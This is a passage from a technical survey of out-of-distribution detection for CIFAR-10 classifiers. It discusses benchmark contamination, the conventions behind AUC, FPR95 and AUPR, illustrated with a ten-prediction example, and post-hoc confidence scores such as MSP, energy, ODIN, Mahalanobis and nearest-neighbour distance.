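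*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, separated near from far unknowns differently. Its near unknowns differ from the training images only in their classes, while its far unknowns also differ obviously in style. Neither definition guarantees that near unknowns are harder to detect. The pretrained network of Fort and colleagues had the same AUC, 0.985, on CIFAR-100 as on Places365, which OpenOOD counts as far. It did better on SVHN (0.996) and Textures (almost 1).

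The term "near" also describes CIFAR-100 only loosely. The dataset includes apples, bottles, telephones, clouds and mountains, which have little in common with frogs or trucks. A single AUC for the whole set averages over these and closer classes such as foxes, so it can be high even when detection is poor on the classes that most resemble the known ones.

### Known classes hidden among the unknowns

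Tiny ImageNet contains many images that a CIFAR-10 classifier can label correctly. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found three cat classes and six dog breeds in it, including golden retrievers and Chihuahuas. They first picked out whole classes that match a CIFAR-10 class, then searched the remaining classes for individual images that show one. They identified 1,207 such images among the 10,000 in Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 among the 36,500 in Places365. OpenOOD v1.5 removes these images, though Zhang and colleagues report 1,203 for Tiny ImageNet.

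Yang and colleagues moved the overlapping images to the known side and retested existing detectors. The AUC of ODIN, a detector introduced with the resized test sets, fell from 0.998 to 0.888 on Tiny ImageNet. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of known images, ODIN had accepted 0.46 percent of unknown images before the change and accepted 55 percent after it. The researchers concluded that such detectors respond strongly to low-level differences between datasets. A detector that rejects every Tiny ImageNet picture scores nearly perfectly if the retrievers are counted as unknown, but scores lower if they are counted as dogs.

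Overlap can also change which detector appears to be better. *COSTARR* (2025) compares the detector it proposes, also called COSTARR, with a rival, using ImageNet classifiers on pictures from Places. COSTARR seemed to do worse. The authors then looked at the images that COSTARR accepted and the rival rejected, and found that they showed ImageNet classes. The authors had an interest in this explanation, but it follows from how the test works, since a detector loses credit for recognizing a dog if the dog is wrongly listed as unknown.

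*ICONIC-444* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a class treated as unknown overlaps with a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In incidental contamination, a known object appears in a picture from an unknown class, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. Yang and colleagues counted all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images as unknown because the class lists are disjoint, but this addresses only categorical contamination. Pictures in the CIFAR-100 classes "cloud", "road" and "sea" could still include an airplane, an automobile or a ship.

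### Which images may be used for tuning

Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier studies for choosing detector settings with the same unknown images they later used for testing, which makes the results too optimistic. For example, a setting may work well on house numbers because of features that only house numbers have.

OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and keeps the other 9,000 for the final test. It also sets aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that do not appear among the unknown test classes. A designer can compare settings on these images without learning anything directly about the unknown test classes.

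Even so, the designer has seen some unknown objects from the same source as one of the near test sets. Chen and colleagues followed a stricter rule, tuning and training everything on CIFAR-10 images and using CIFAR-100 images only in the final test. Their result is therefore a better guide to what a designer can achieve without any examples of unknown classes. The OpenOOD rule suits designers who can collect a few such examples but can't predict which classes will appear in use.

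### Taking unknowns from inside the dataset

Another way to avoid differences between datasets is to split CIFAR-10 itself. *LoD* (2025) describes a common version, in which the classifier trains only on six randomly chosen classes and the other four are treated as unknown. Since all the images come from one dataset, the detector has to rely mostly on what the pictures show.

The disadvantage is that the test no longer uses a ten-class classifier. A network trained on only six classes may learn fewer features that could help distinguish an unknown class. The test also includes only four unknown classes. Its openness is about 13 percent by the formula of Scheirer and colleagues, compared with 59 percent for ten known classes and a hundred unknown ones. *LoD* also uses larger variants, with four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 10 or 50 non-overlapping CIFAR-100 classes as unknown. These add variety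 but leave the classifier with even fewer classes.

The result also depends on which classes are known and which are unknown. *CSI* trained detectors on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, which is an extreme split. With cats as the known class, the AUC was 0.928 for ships but only 0.670 for dogs. Swapping the known and unknown classes can also change the AUC. A detector trained on automobiles separated them from trucks with an AUC of 0.950, while one trained on trucks separated them from automobiles with an AUC of 0.723. There are 210 ways to choose four unknown classes from ten, so a single random split is a poor basis for comparing detectors.

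Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found unknown images inside a dataset without removing any of its classes. They started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image with the help of reverse image search and descriptions from an AI model, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 images as unknown. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 were too ambiguous to use. Even with larger pictures and several sources of evidence, annotators often struggle to establish that an image belongs to no known class.

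The 655 images are also very hard for detectors. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of known images, every combination of classifier and detector accepted at least 51 percent of these 655. This may be partly because they were collected in the same way as the known images, so detectors had no difference in source to use. But they are also unusually easy to mistake for known classes, since they were in the dataset because people had made that mistake. The experiment does not separate the two effects. CIFAR-10's mislabelled fox is the same kind of image, but it counts as known in Chen and colleagues' pool.

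### What the pool leaves out

The unknown classes come from CIFAR-100, whose creators chose them for another purpose. Each class has 100 test images, so raccoons, telephones and clouds carry equal weight. In real use, one unknown class may be common and the others absent. A wildlife camera might record raccoons every night but no telephones, so its operator would need the result for raccoons rather than the average over a hundred classes.

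The even split between known and unknown images is also a choice. Suppose only 1 percent of 10,000 images came from unknown classes. A classifier with 90.4 percent accuracy on known classes would mislabel about 950 of the 9,900 known-class images and all 100 unknown-class images. About 90 percent of the wrong predictions would then be ordinary mistakes on known classes, whereas 91 percent of those in Chen and colleagues' pool come from unknown classes. A confidence score that detects one kind of error better than the other could look strong on one mix and weak on the other. Precision at a given threshold would also change.

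## What the ROC curve of a mixed pool measures

Each threshold splits the ranked pool into accepted and rejected predictions at a different place. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results for all thresholds, and the area under the curve (AUC) reduces them to one number. For the pool that Chen and colleagues use, the AUC is a weighted average of how well the score ranks correct predictions above mistakes on known classes and how well it ranks them above unknown-class images. The weights depend on the make-up of the pool.

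The table shows this with ten invented predictions, sorted from highest score to lowest. Four are correct, two are mistakes on known classes, and four are labels given to images from unknown classes. Each row gives the result of accepting that prediction and all those above it.

| Score | Prediction | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 1/4 | 0/6 |
| 0.97 | unknown class | 1/4 | 1/6 |
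| 0.95 | correct | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.90 | correct | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.80 | mistake | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.70 | unknown class | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.60 | correct | 4/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.55 | mistake | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.50 | unknown class | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 0.40 | unknown class | 4/4 | 6/6 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate, which is the share of correct predictions that the system accepts, against the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts. As we go down the table, each correct prediction moves the curve up by a quarter and each wrong one moves it right by a sixth. If all the correct predictions came first, the curve would rise straight to the top before moving right, and the area under it would be 1. A random order gives an area of about 0.5.

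The curve moves right six times, once for each wrong prediction. Its height at each step is the share of correct predictions that score above that wrong one. The six heights are 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, and their average, 19/24 or about 0.79, is the AUC. The AUC is therefore also the chance that a random correct prediction outranks a random wrong one. We can compute it without drawing the curve, as the share of pairs in the right order, with each tie counting as half.

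| Pairs compared | In the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| correct prediction above mistake | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| correct prediction above unknown-class image | 12 of 16 | 0.750 |
| correct prediction above either kind of error | 19 of 24 | 0.792 |
| mistake above unknown-class image | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| any known-class image above unknown-class image | 17 of 24 | 0.708 |

### Splitting the area in two

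Pick a correct prediction and a wrong one at random. Let w be the share of mistakes on known classes among all the wrong predictions. The wrong one is then such a mistake with probability w, and an unknown-class image with probability 1 − w. It follows that

correct-versus-rest AUC = w × (AUC against mistakes) + (1 − w) × (AUC against unknown-class images).

In the example, two of the six wrong predictions are mistakes, so w is 1/3, and 1/3 × 7/8 + 2/3 × 12/16 gives 19/24 again.

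Chen and colleagues did not publish an AUC for CIFAR-100 images alone, but it can be calculated from the identity. For the maximum softmax probability (MSP), they report an AUC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 images alone and 0.89 on the mixed pool. Of the pool's 10,960 wrong predictions, 960 are mistakes on CIFAR-10 images, so w is 0.088. This gives an AUC of about 0.888 against CIFAR-100 images alone, although the published figures are rounded to two decimals and the true value could be anywhere from 0.882 to 0.894. The MSP was therefore roughly as good at ranking unknown-class images below correct predictions as it was at ranking ordinary mistakes below them.

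Mistakes carry so little weight in the pool's AUC that an experimenter who reports only that figure could easily overlook progress in detecting them. Suppose a new score ranked every mistake below every correct prediction but did no better than the MSP on unknown-class images. The AUC against mistakes would rise from 0.91 to 1, but the pool's AUC would rise by only 0.008.

### What counts as a positive

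ROC analysis measures how well a score separates one group of items, the positives, from the rest, the negatives. Chen and colleagues count correct predictions as positives. Zhang and colleagues follow the more common practice in research on unknown classes. They count unknown-class images as positives and all known-class images, including misclassified ones, as negatives, and they use a score that rises as an image looks less familiar.

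Swapping the positives and negatives while reversing the sign of the score does not change the AUC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, every pair stays in the same order. The AUC does depend on how the misclassified known-class images are grouped. Chen and colleagues group them with the unknown-class images, while the benchmark convention groups them with the correctly labelled ones.

The benchmark convention has an identity of its own, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, derive from the law of total probability. If a is the classifier's accuracy on known classes,

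known-versus-unknown AUC = a × (AUC of correct predictions against unknown-class images) + (1 − a) × (AUC of mistakes against unknown-class images).

In the ten-image example, this is 4/6 × 12/16 + 2/6 × 5/8 = 17/24. Both identities contain the comparison between correct predictions and unknown-class images, but they differ in how the mistakes are counted.

Hendrycks and Gimpel define the positives in one passage as correctly classified in-distribution test images, and in a later one as all test images from the known dataset. Their results suggest that they used only the correctly classified ones. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets are the same size, yet the reported share of positives against Gaussian noise is 49 percent for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 43 percent for the less accurate CIFAR-100 one. If they did use only correctly classified images, their AUC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against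 scenes excludes the classifier's mistakes. Including the mistakes as positives would lower it to about 0.93 if the MSP did not separate them from scenes. The difference is small because that classifier was wrong on only 5 percent of its test images.

Two hypothetical detectors show how much results can differ between the conventions. One separates known-class from unknown-class images perfectly but cannot detect which known-class images the classifier got wrong. The other perfectly separates correctly classified images from the rest but cannot distinguish a misclassified known-class image from an unknown-class image. On Chen and colleagues' pool, they would get the following results.

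| Detector | Correct-versus-rest AUC | Known-versus-unknown AUC |
|---|---|---|
| perfect on unknown classes only | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| perfect on correctness only | 1.000 | 0.952 |

Each detector is perfect under one convention and loses less than 0.05 under the other. The losses grow as the classifier becomes less accurate. For the network trained with wrong labels, which is 77.4 percent accurate, the figures fall from 0.956 to 0.908 and from 0.952 to 0.887.

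A different mix of images can lower the correct-versus-rest AUC much further. With only 1 percent of images from unknown classes, most wrong predictions are errors on known-class images, and the detector that is perfect on unknown classes would have a correct-versus-rest AUC of only 0.55, even though its known-versus-unknown AUC would still be 1. A correct-versus-rest AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the classifier's accuracy and the numbers of known-class and unknown-class images.

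### Real detectors change places

Existing scores come close to these extremes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that share one architecture but differ in training, and reported separate AUCs for correct predictions and mistakes. The table gives the average AUCs for three detectors: the MSP, KNN (the distance to the nearest training images in feature space) and GRAM (a comparison of activation statistics in many layers with those seen in training).

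| Detector | Correct against mistakes | Correct against unknown | Mistakes against unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

All three detectors separate correct predictions from unknown-class images about equally well. GRAM does so without any information about whether the label is right, much like the first imaginary detector. If we assume equal numbers of known-class and unknown-class images and the standard network's 76.2 percent accuracy, applying the two identities to these averages gives a correct-versus-rest AUC of about 0.90 for the MSP, 0.84 for KNN and 0.82 for GRAM. The known-versus-unknown AUCs are 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, which reverses the ranking even though the detectors' scores are the same.

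GRAM may not perform as well on CIFAR-10 as it did in this study, whose averages include handwritten digits and synthetic images. When Zhang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on near unknowns, GRAM scored 0.587 and the MSP scored 0.880.

The ImageNet-OOD experiments show a smaller reversal on unknown images chosen to resemble the known ones in everything but class. Yang and colleagues compared the MSP with the maximum logit, averaging over 13 networks. The maximum logit had the higher known-versus-unknown AUC (0.805 against 0.798), but the MSP had the higher correct-versus-rest AUC (0.869 against 0.841). The maximum logit was no better than the MSP at ranking unknown-class images below correct predictions (0.863 against 0.869). Its known-versus-unknown advantage came from giving misclassified images higher scores, which raised the AUC of mistakes against unknown images from 0.547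 to 0.618. This helps someone looking for new classes but makes the score worse for filtering out wrong labels.

Researchers disagree about which convention should be the standard. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for correct-versus-rest because a system that calls for help when confidence is low should do so for any prediction likely to be wrong. They even count a misclassified known-class image as "unknown" to the classifier. By contrast, Krumpl and colleagues want a detector of unknown classes to work equally well on known-class images the classifier got right and on those it got wrong, since otherwise its apparent skill may partly come from spotting mistakes. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, but a paper that reports the AUC for one convention and motivates it with the purpose of the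 other is misleading.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) raises a different objection to known-versus-unknown AUC: a system can score perfectly on it while mislabelling the known-class images it accepts. The authors prefer to track the share of known-class images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. When the threshold accepts everything, this share equals the classifier's accuracy. Plotting it against the share of unknown-class images accepted gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the accuracy multiplied by the AUC of correct predictions against unknown-class images. For Chen and colleagues' classifier with the MSP, the area is 0.904 × 0.888, or about 0.80. The measure usefully penalizes an inaccurate classifier, but a low value doesn't show whether the labels or the ranking are at fault.

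### The ideal score is different too

The conventions would disagree even if someone could compute the best possible score for each. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to the detection of unknown images. The best score is the ratio between how probable an image is among unknown images and how probable it is among known ones. The classifier's label does not enter into it. Applying the same lemma to correct-versus-rest gives a score that ranks images by

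P(label correct | image) = P(known class | image) × P(label correct | image and known class).

A sharp photograph of a raccoon should score low because it probably belongs to no known class. A blurred photograph of what could be a cat or a dog should also score low, because the predicted label may well be wrong. Which of them should score lower depends on how common images from unknown classes are in the pool, so the best ranking for one pool may not be the best for another.

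To measure how much this matters for existing methods, Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen of them in two ways. The first ranking was by how well they told CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The second was by how well they found the CIFAR-10 images on which the classifier's expected loss most exceeded the lowest achievable, with about fifty human labels per image as the reference. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A third ranking, by how much the average loss falls when the system rejects doubtful CIFAR-10 images, agreed closely with the second, with a correlation of 0.96. With only fourteen methods, 0.18 is an imprecise estimate, and other loss functions gave correlations of 0.22 to 0.53 with the detection rankings. Still, how well a method detected CIFAR-100 images was a weak guide to how well it filtered out ordinary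 mistakes.

### The false positive rate at 95 percent

A deployed system uses one threshold, so many papers also report a single point on the curve. The false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of negatives that pass when the threshold is set so that 95 percent of positives pass. A lower FPR95 is better.

The choice of positives changes FPR95 even when the groups of images stay the same. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats known-class images as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of unknown-class images that the system accepts while accepting 95 percent of the known ones. In *MorphSNN* (2026), FPR95 is the share of known-class images that the system wrongly flags while catching 95 percent of the unknown ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats unknown images as positives but still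 sets the threshold to accept 95 percent of the known ones.

The groups in the ten-image example are so small that 95 percent of either one means all of it. Accepting all six known-class images requires a threshold of 0.55, which also accepts two of the four unknown-class images, for an FPR95 of 0.50. Rejecting all four unknown-class images requires a threshold above 0.97, which also rejects five of the six known-class images, for an FPR95 of 0.83. Both values come from the same scores, with the same AUC of 17/24, so a reader comparing FPR95 across papers has to check which group the 95 percent refers to.

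When correct predictions are the positives, FPR95 is a weighted average, as the AUC is. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of correct predictions, FPR95 equals w times the share of mistakes accepted plus (1 − w) times the share of unknown-class images accepted, where w is the fraction of negatives that are mistakes.

### Precision, recall and the mix of images

Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and the area under it (AUPR) is roughly the average of the precision at each correct prediction in the ranked list. The AUPR for the ten predictions is 0.75.

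A random score has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the share of positives, but its AUPR is about equal to that share. On Chen and colleagues' pool, its AUPR would be 0.45 with correct predictions as positives and 0.55 with wrong ones. The confidence scores of Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier separated its correct predictions from its mistakes with an AUC of 0.93. For the same ranking of the same images, the AUPR rounded to 1.00 with correct predictions as positives, where a random score would get 0.95, and was 0.43 with mistakes as positives, where a random score would get 0.05. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives a similar simulated case with rare positives, in which the AUC is 0.95 and the average precision is 0.32.

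Replacing each unknown-class image in the example with ten copies that have the same score shows which measures depend on the mix. The known-versus-unknown AUC stays at 0.71 because the fraction of pairs in the right order doesn't change, and the known-versus-unknown FPR95 also stays the same. The correct-versus-rest AUC falls from 0.79 to 0.76 because unknown-class images now make up more of the rest, and this score separates them from correct predictions less well than it separates misclassified known-class images. The AUPR for correct predictions falls from 0.75 to 0.39.

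Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR because they considered AUC less suitable when one group is much larger than the other. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this widespread view. They prove that

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPR = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items scoring above t],

where each average runs over the scores t of the positives. The share of negatives is the same for every detector tested on a given pool, so it cannot explain why the two measures prefer different detectors. The division inside the second average can. Few items score above a high threshold, so a negative near the top of the list costs more AUPR than one further down. In AUC, every pair in the wrong order costs the same.

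In the example, an unknown-class image ranks directly above a correct prediction twice, at scores of 0.97 and 0.95 and at 0.70 and 0.60. Swapping either pair raises the correct-versus-rest AUC by 1/24. Swapping the upper pair raises the AUPR from 0.75 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.77. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPR should depend on which errors are harmful rather than on how rare the positives are. AUPR with correct predictions as positives suits someone who will act only on the most confident labels and for whom a wrong label would do serious harm. McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPR can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are common over those where they are rare, which for a classifier could mean easy classes over hard ones.

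### What the area leaves out

AUC gives equal weight to every part of the horizontal axis, including thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose the operator of Chen and colleagues' classifier can accept at most 1 percent of the wrong predictions, or about 110 of the 10,960. Then only the leftmost hundredth of the graph matters, because the thresholds to its right let through too many errors.

Detectors with equal AUCs can therefore perform very differently in use. Suppose detector A ranks a fifth of the unknown-class images above every known-class image and the rest below them all. Detector B ranks four fifths of the known-class images above every unknown-class image and the remaining fifth below them all. Both have a known-versus-unknown AUC of 0.80. If the user must accept 95 percent of known-class images, A accepts 20 percent of the unknown-class images and B accepts all of them. If the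 user can check a fifth of the known-class images by hand, B accepts no unknown-class images, while A still accepts 20 percent. FPR95 would favor A, but only because it is measured at the first user's requirement of accepting 95 percent of known-class images.

For this reason, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, lists the detector with the best AUC separately from the one with the best FPR95. It advises users to decide on a priority, such as ranking, false alarms at a set threshold or speed of detection, before choosing a detector.

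AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all ten scores in the example leaves it at 19/24. But a threshold of 0.60, which used to accept all four correct predictions, now rejects one of them because its score has fallen from 0.60 to 0.36. Retraining a classifier can also shift its scores, so the old threshold may no longer work even if the AUC on a new test matches the old one.

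Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on the score values themselves, the area under the threshold curve. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on monitoring arc welding, describes it as measuring how well separated the scores of known and unknown inputs are. A wide gap leaves more room for error in placing the threshold. But squaring the scores would change this measure too, even though a user who also squared the threshold would accept the same images. This makes it hard to use for comparing an MSP, which lies between 0.1 and 1, with a logit or a distance that has no fixed scale.

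## Scores read from the classifier's outputs and last layer

The most common confidence scores use the probabilities, the logits or the last hidden layer's features, all of which a trained classifier already computes. Researchers call a score post-hoc if they can calculate it without retraining the network.

Each step from features to logits to probabilities loses information. ResNet-18, the 18-layer network in most recent CIFAR-10 tests, has 512 features and ten logits, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. Softmax loses more, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A score based on probabilities therefore uses less information than one based on features, but it also includes less irrelevant variation.

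### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

The MSP uses only the largest of the ten softmax outputs. Entropy uses all ten:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_10 log p_10).

The entropy H of the ten output probabilities, computed with natural logarithms, is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when all ten are equal. Low entropy means high confidence, so the score is −H.

Suppose one image gets 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", while another gets 0.5 for "cat" and the rest split equally among the other nine classes. Both have an MSP of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.79. If the probabilities are accurate for known classes, each predicted label has a 50% chance of being right, so the difference in entropy doesn't help filter out mistakes. It might help detect unknown classes, because the first image looks like an animal that is hard to identify, while the second has no clear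 alternative to "cat".

Scores based on probabilities are best at catching ordinary mistakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) found that the MSP and generalized entropy, a variant of entropy that gives small probabilities more weight, were among the best scores for this on both types of network it tested. Both scores fail when the network gives a raccoon a probability near one for "dog", because a high MSP and near-zero entropy both indicate a known class.

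### Maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit is the largest of the ten logits before softmax. The energy score combines all ten:

S = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10)).

The energy score S is the log-sum-exp of the logits. The energy itself is −S, and papers use its negative so that a higher score means more confidence. With ten classes, S exceeds the maximum logit by at most log 10, or 2.30, so the two scores usually rank images similarly.

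Both depend on the level of the logits, which softmax removes.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then nine 0s | 0.451 | 2 | 2.80 |
| 12, then nine 10s | 0.451 | 12 | 12.80 |

The MSP cannot distinguish these images, but their energy scores differ by 10. The argument for energy is that an unfamiliar image contains few of the patterns the network has learned, so all its logits tend to be low. On that view, the second image contains many familiar patterns but is hard to classify. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticize the MSP because softmax discards the absolute size of the logits, and the maximum logit score because it discards the other nine logits.

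Energy can fail as a filter for wrong labels. Taking the logarithm of the MSP and rearranging gives

S = maximum logit − log(MSP).

For a given maximum logit, the energy score therefore rises as the label becomes more doubtful. Ten logits of 2 give a score of 4.30, higher than the 2.80 in the table, although the label is a pure guess. The energy score also fails on an unknown object that strongly activates the features of a known class, because the object gets a high logit.

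Ordinary training makes the second row of the table unlikely. For each training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the ten logits is the softmax outputs minus the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These differences add to zero, so training on this loss doesn't change the sum of the final layer's weight vectors. Weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks all the weights, pulls that sum towards zero. The logits of every image then average about zero, whereas those in the second row average 10.2. Energy can still rank images differently from the MSP, but it adds less information than the example suggests.

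### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before softmax. Raising T makes the ten probabilities more equal and lowering it makes them less equal, but the predicted class stays the same. Engineers usually choose T to calibrate the probabilities on held-out images from the known classes.

Temperature scaling can change the MSP's ranking of images when there are ten classes, but not when there are two. The following two images are a ten-class counterexample to the statement in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of uncertainty scores unchanged.

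| Logits | MSP at T = 0.5 | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then nine 0s | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.1002 |
| 2, 1.5, then eight −10s | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.1010 |

The image in the second row has the higher MSP at a temperature of 1 and the lower one at 0.5. The order changes at about 0.68. The reason is clearer if the MSP is turned upside down:

1 / MSP = 1 + Σ exp(−gap_j / T),

where the sum runs over the nine other classes and gap_j is the top logit's lead over class j. At a low temperature, the smallest gap dominates the sum. It is 2 for the first image and only 0.5 for the second. At a very high temperature, the ranking depends on the average gap, which is 2 for the first image and 10.7 for the second.

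Liang and colleagues use the average gap as a score, which they call LogitGap. They recommend averaging over only the classes with the highest logits, because the logits of the least likely classes add noise. Their theoretical comparison favours LogitGap over the softmax score at temperatures above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes this threshold is 18, so the result does not cover the ordinary MSP, which uses a temperature of 1. As the temperature rises further, the two rankings converge. If the logits average zero, the average gap over all nine other classes is 10/9 of the maximum logit. In that case, LogitGap without the restriction to top classes, the maximum logit and the high-temperature MSP all rank images in essentially the same order.

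ODIN, the 2017 detector that came with the flawed resized test sets, combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. It calculates how each pixel value affects the largest softmax output, then moves every value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises that output:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of log p_max with respect to x).

ODIN's score is the MSP of the altered image at the chosen temperature. The method relies on the change raising confidence more for known images than for unknown ones. Nothing guarantees this, and the best ε may differ from one set of unknown images to another. ODIN also needs a backward pass and a second forward pass for every image.

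### Distance to the class means

Scores based on distance use the features directly. The Mahalanobis score starts by averaging the features of each class's training images to get ten class means μ_c. It also estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. For an image with features h, the squared distance to class c is

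D_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

and the score is minus the smallest of the ten distances.

The covariance matrix sets the unit of distance in each direction. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image that differs from the class mean by 3 in the first feature has a squared distance of 9, while one that differs by only 0.5 in the second has a squared distance of 25. The larger distance is sensible if the second feature is nearly constant among dogs because it marks something all dogs share. If it is nearly constant for an unrelated reason, a trivial difference counts as strong evidence of an unknown class.

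With 512 features, some directions have very little variation, and small errors in estimating that variation can greatly change the distance. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) lists this collapse of the covariance estimate as a typical failure of the method. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula also assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, which may not hold in a deep network.

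The relative Mahalanobis score partly fixes this problem. It fits one more bell curve to all the training images together and subtracts the distance to that curve's centre from the distance to each class mean. Anything that makes an image unusual compared with the whole training set adds to both distances, so the subtraction largely cancels it.

### Distance to the nearest training images

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the features of every training image, usually after dividing each list of features by its length, and finds the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest stored neighbour:

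S = −‖h/‖h‖ − h_(k)/‖h_(k)‖‖.

Using the k-th nearest neighbour rather than the nearest one makes the score less sensitive to a single unusual training image. Some versions instead average the distances to the k nearest neighbours.

After the division, all the features lie on a sphere, so distance depends only on the angle between two lists of features. An image whose features point in the same direction as a dog's but are much weaker therefore gets the same score as the dog. The score also fails when an unknown object's features fall among those of a known class's training images, as dogs' did among cats' in the three-class network described earlier. *CORE* describes another problem, called hubness. In spaces with many dimensions, a few stored points can be the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many others, which makes some unknown images look deceptively close to the training data.

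The method also needs more storage. For CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, it keeps 50,000 lists of 512 features, or 25.6 million numbers. The Mahalanobis score needs about 267,000 for its ten means and covariance matrix.

### The 2023 baseline on CIFAR-10

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times, with an average accuracy of 95.06 percent. The table gives their known-versus-unknown AUCs for the benchmark's two near and four far sets, in percent, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

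| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 88.09 ± 0.31 | 90.97 ± 0.52 |
| ODIN | 82.87 ± 1.85 | 87.96 ± 0.61 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 ± 0.47 | 91.10 ± 0.89 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 ± 0.28 | 92.20 ± 0.21 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |

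The MSP, maximum logit and energy are too close to rank from three runs. Temperature scaling can reorder images, but it made almost no difference to detection here, raising the near AUC by only 0.06. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result on their mixed pool.

Nearest neighbour beats the MSP by 2.61 points on near unknowns, far more than the variation between runs, but it still makes many errors. At thresholds that catch 95 percent of the near unknowns, the MSP rejects 48 percent of the known images and nearest neighbour rejects 34 percent, according to the benchmark figures that Yahiaoui and colleagues list.

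ODIN scores below the MSP, the score it was designed to improve, but a newer test gives the opposite result. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC of 95.16 for ODIN and 91.28 for the MSP, using its own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The averages cover six sets of unknown images: house numbers, textures, Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, including the flawed resized version. The two papers also use different networks and settings, so they don't isolate the cause of the difference, but they show that an average AUC means little without the list of unknown images.

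Changing how the network is trained can help more than changing the score, even if training uses no images from outside the ten classes. In the same benchmark, LogitNorm, which normalizes the logits during training, reached 92.33 on near unknowns and 96.74 on far ones. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognize how far an image has been rotated, reached 92.68 on near unknowns. Both methods require training a new classifier, which may not be an option.

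### Post-hoc scores of 2025 and 2026

Recent post-hoc methods mostly combine or extend the scores above. Three 2026 papers report results on CIFAR-10, and their gains are much larger on easy unknown classes than on those close to the known classes.

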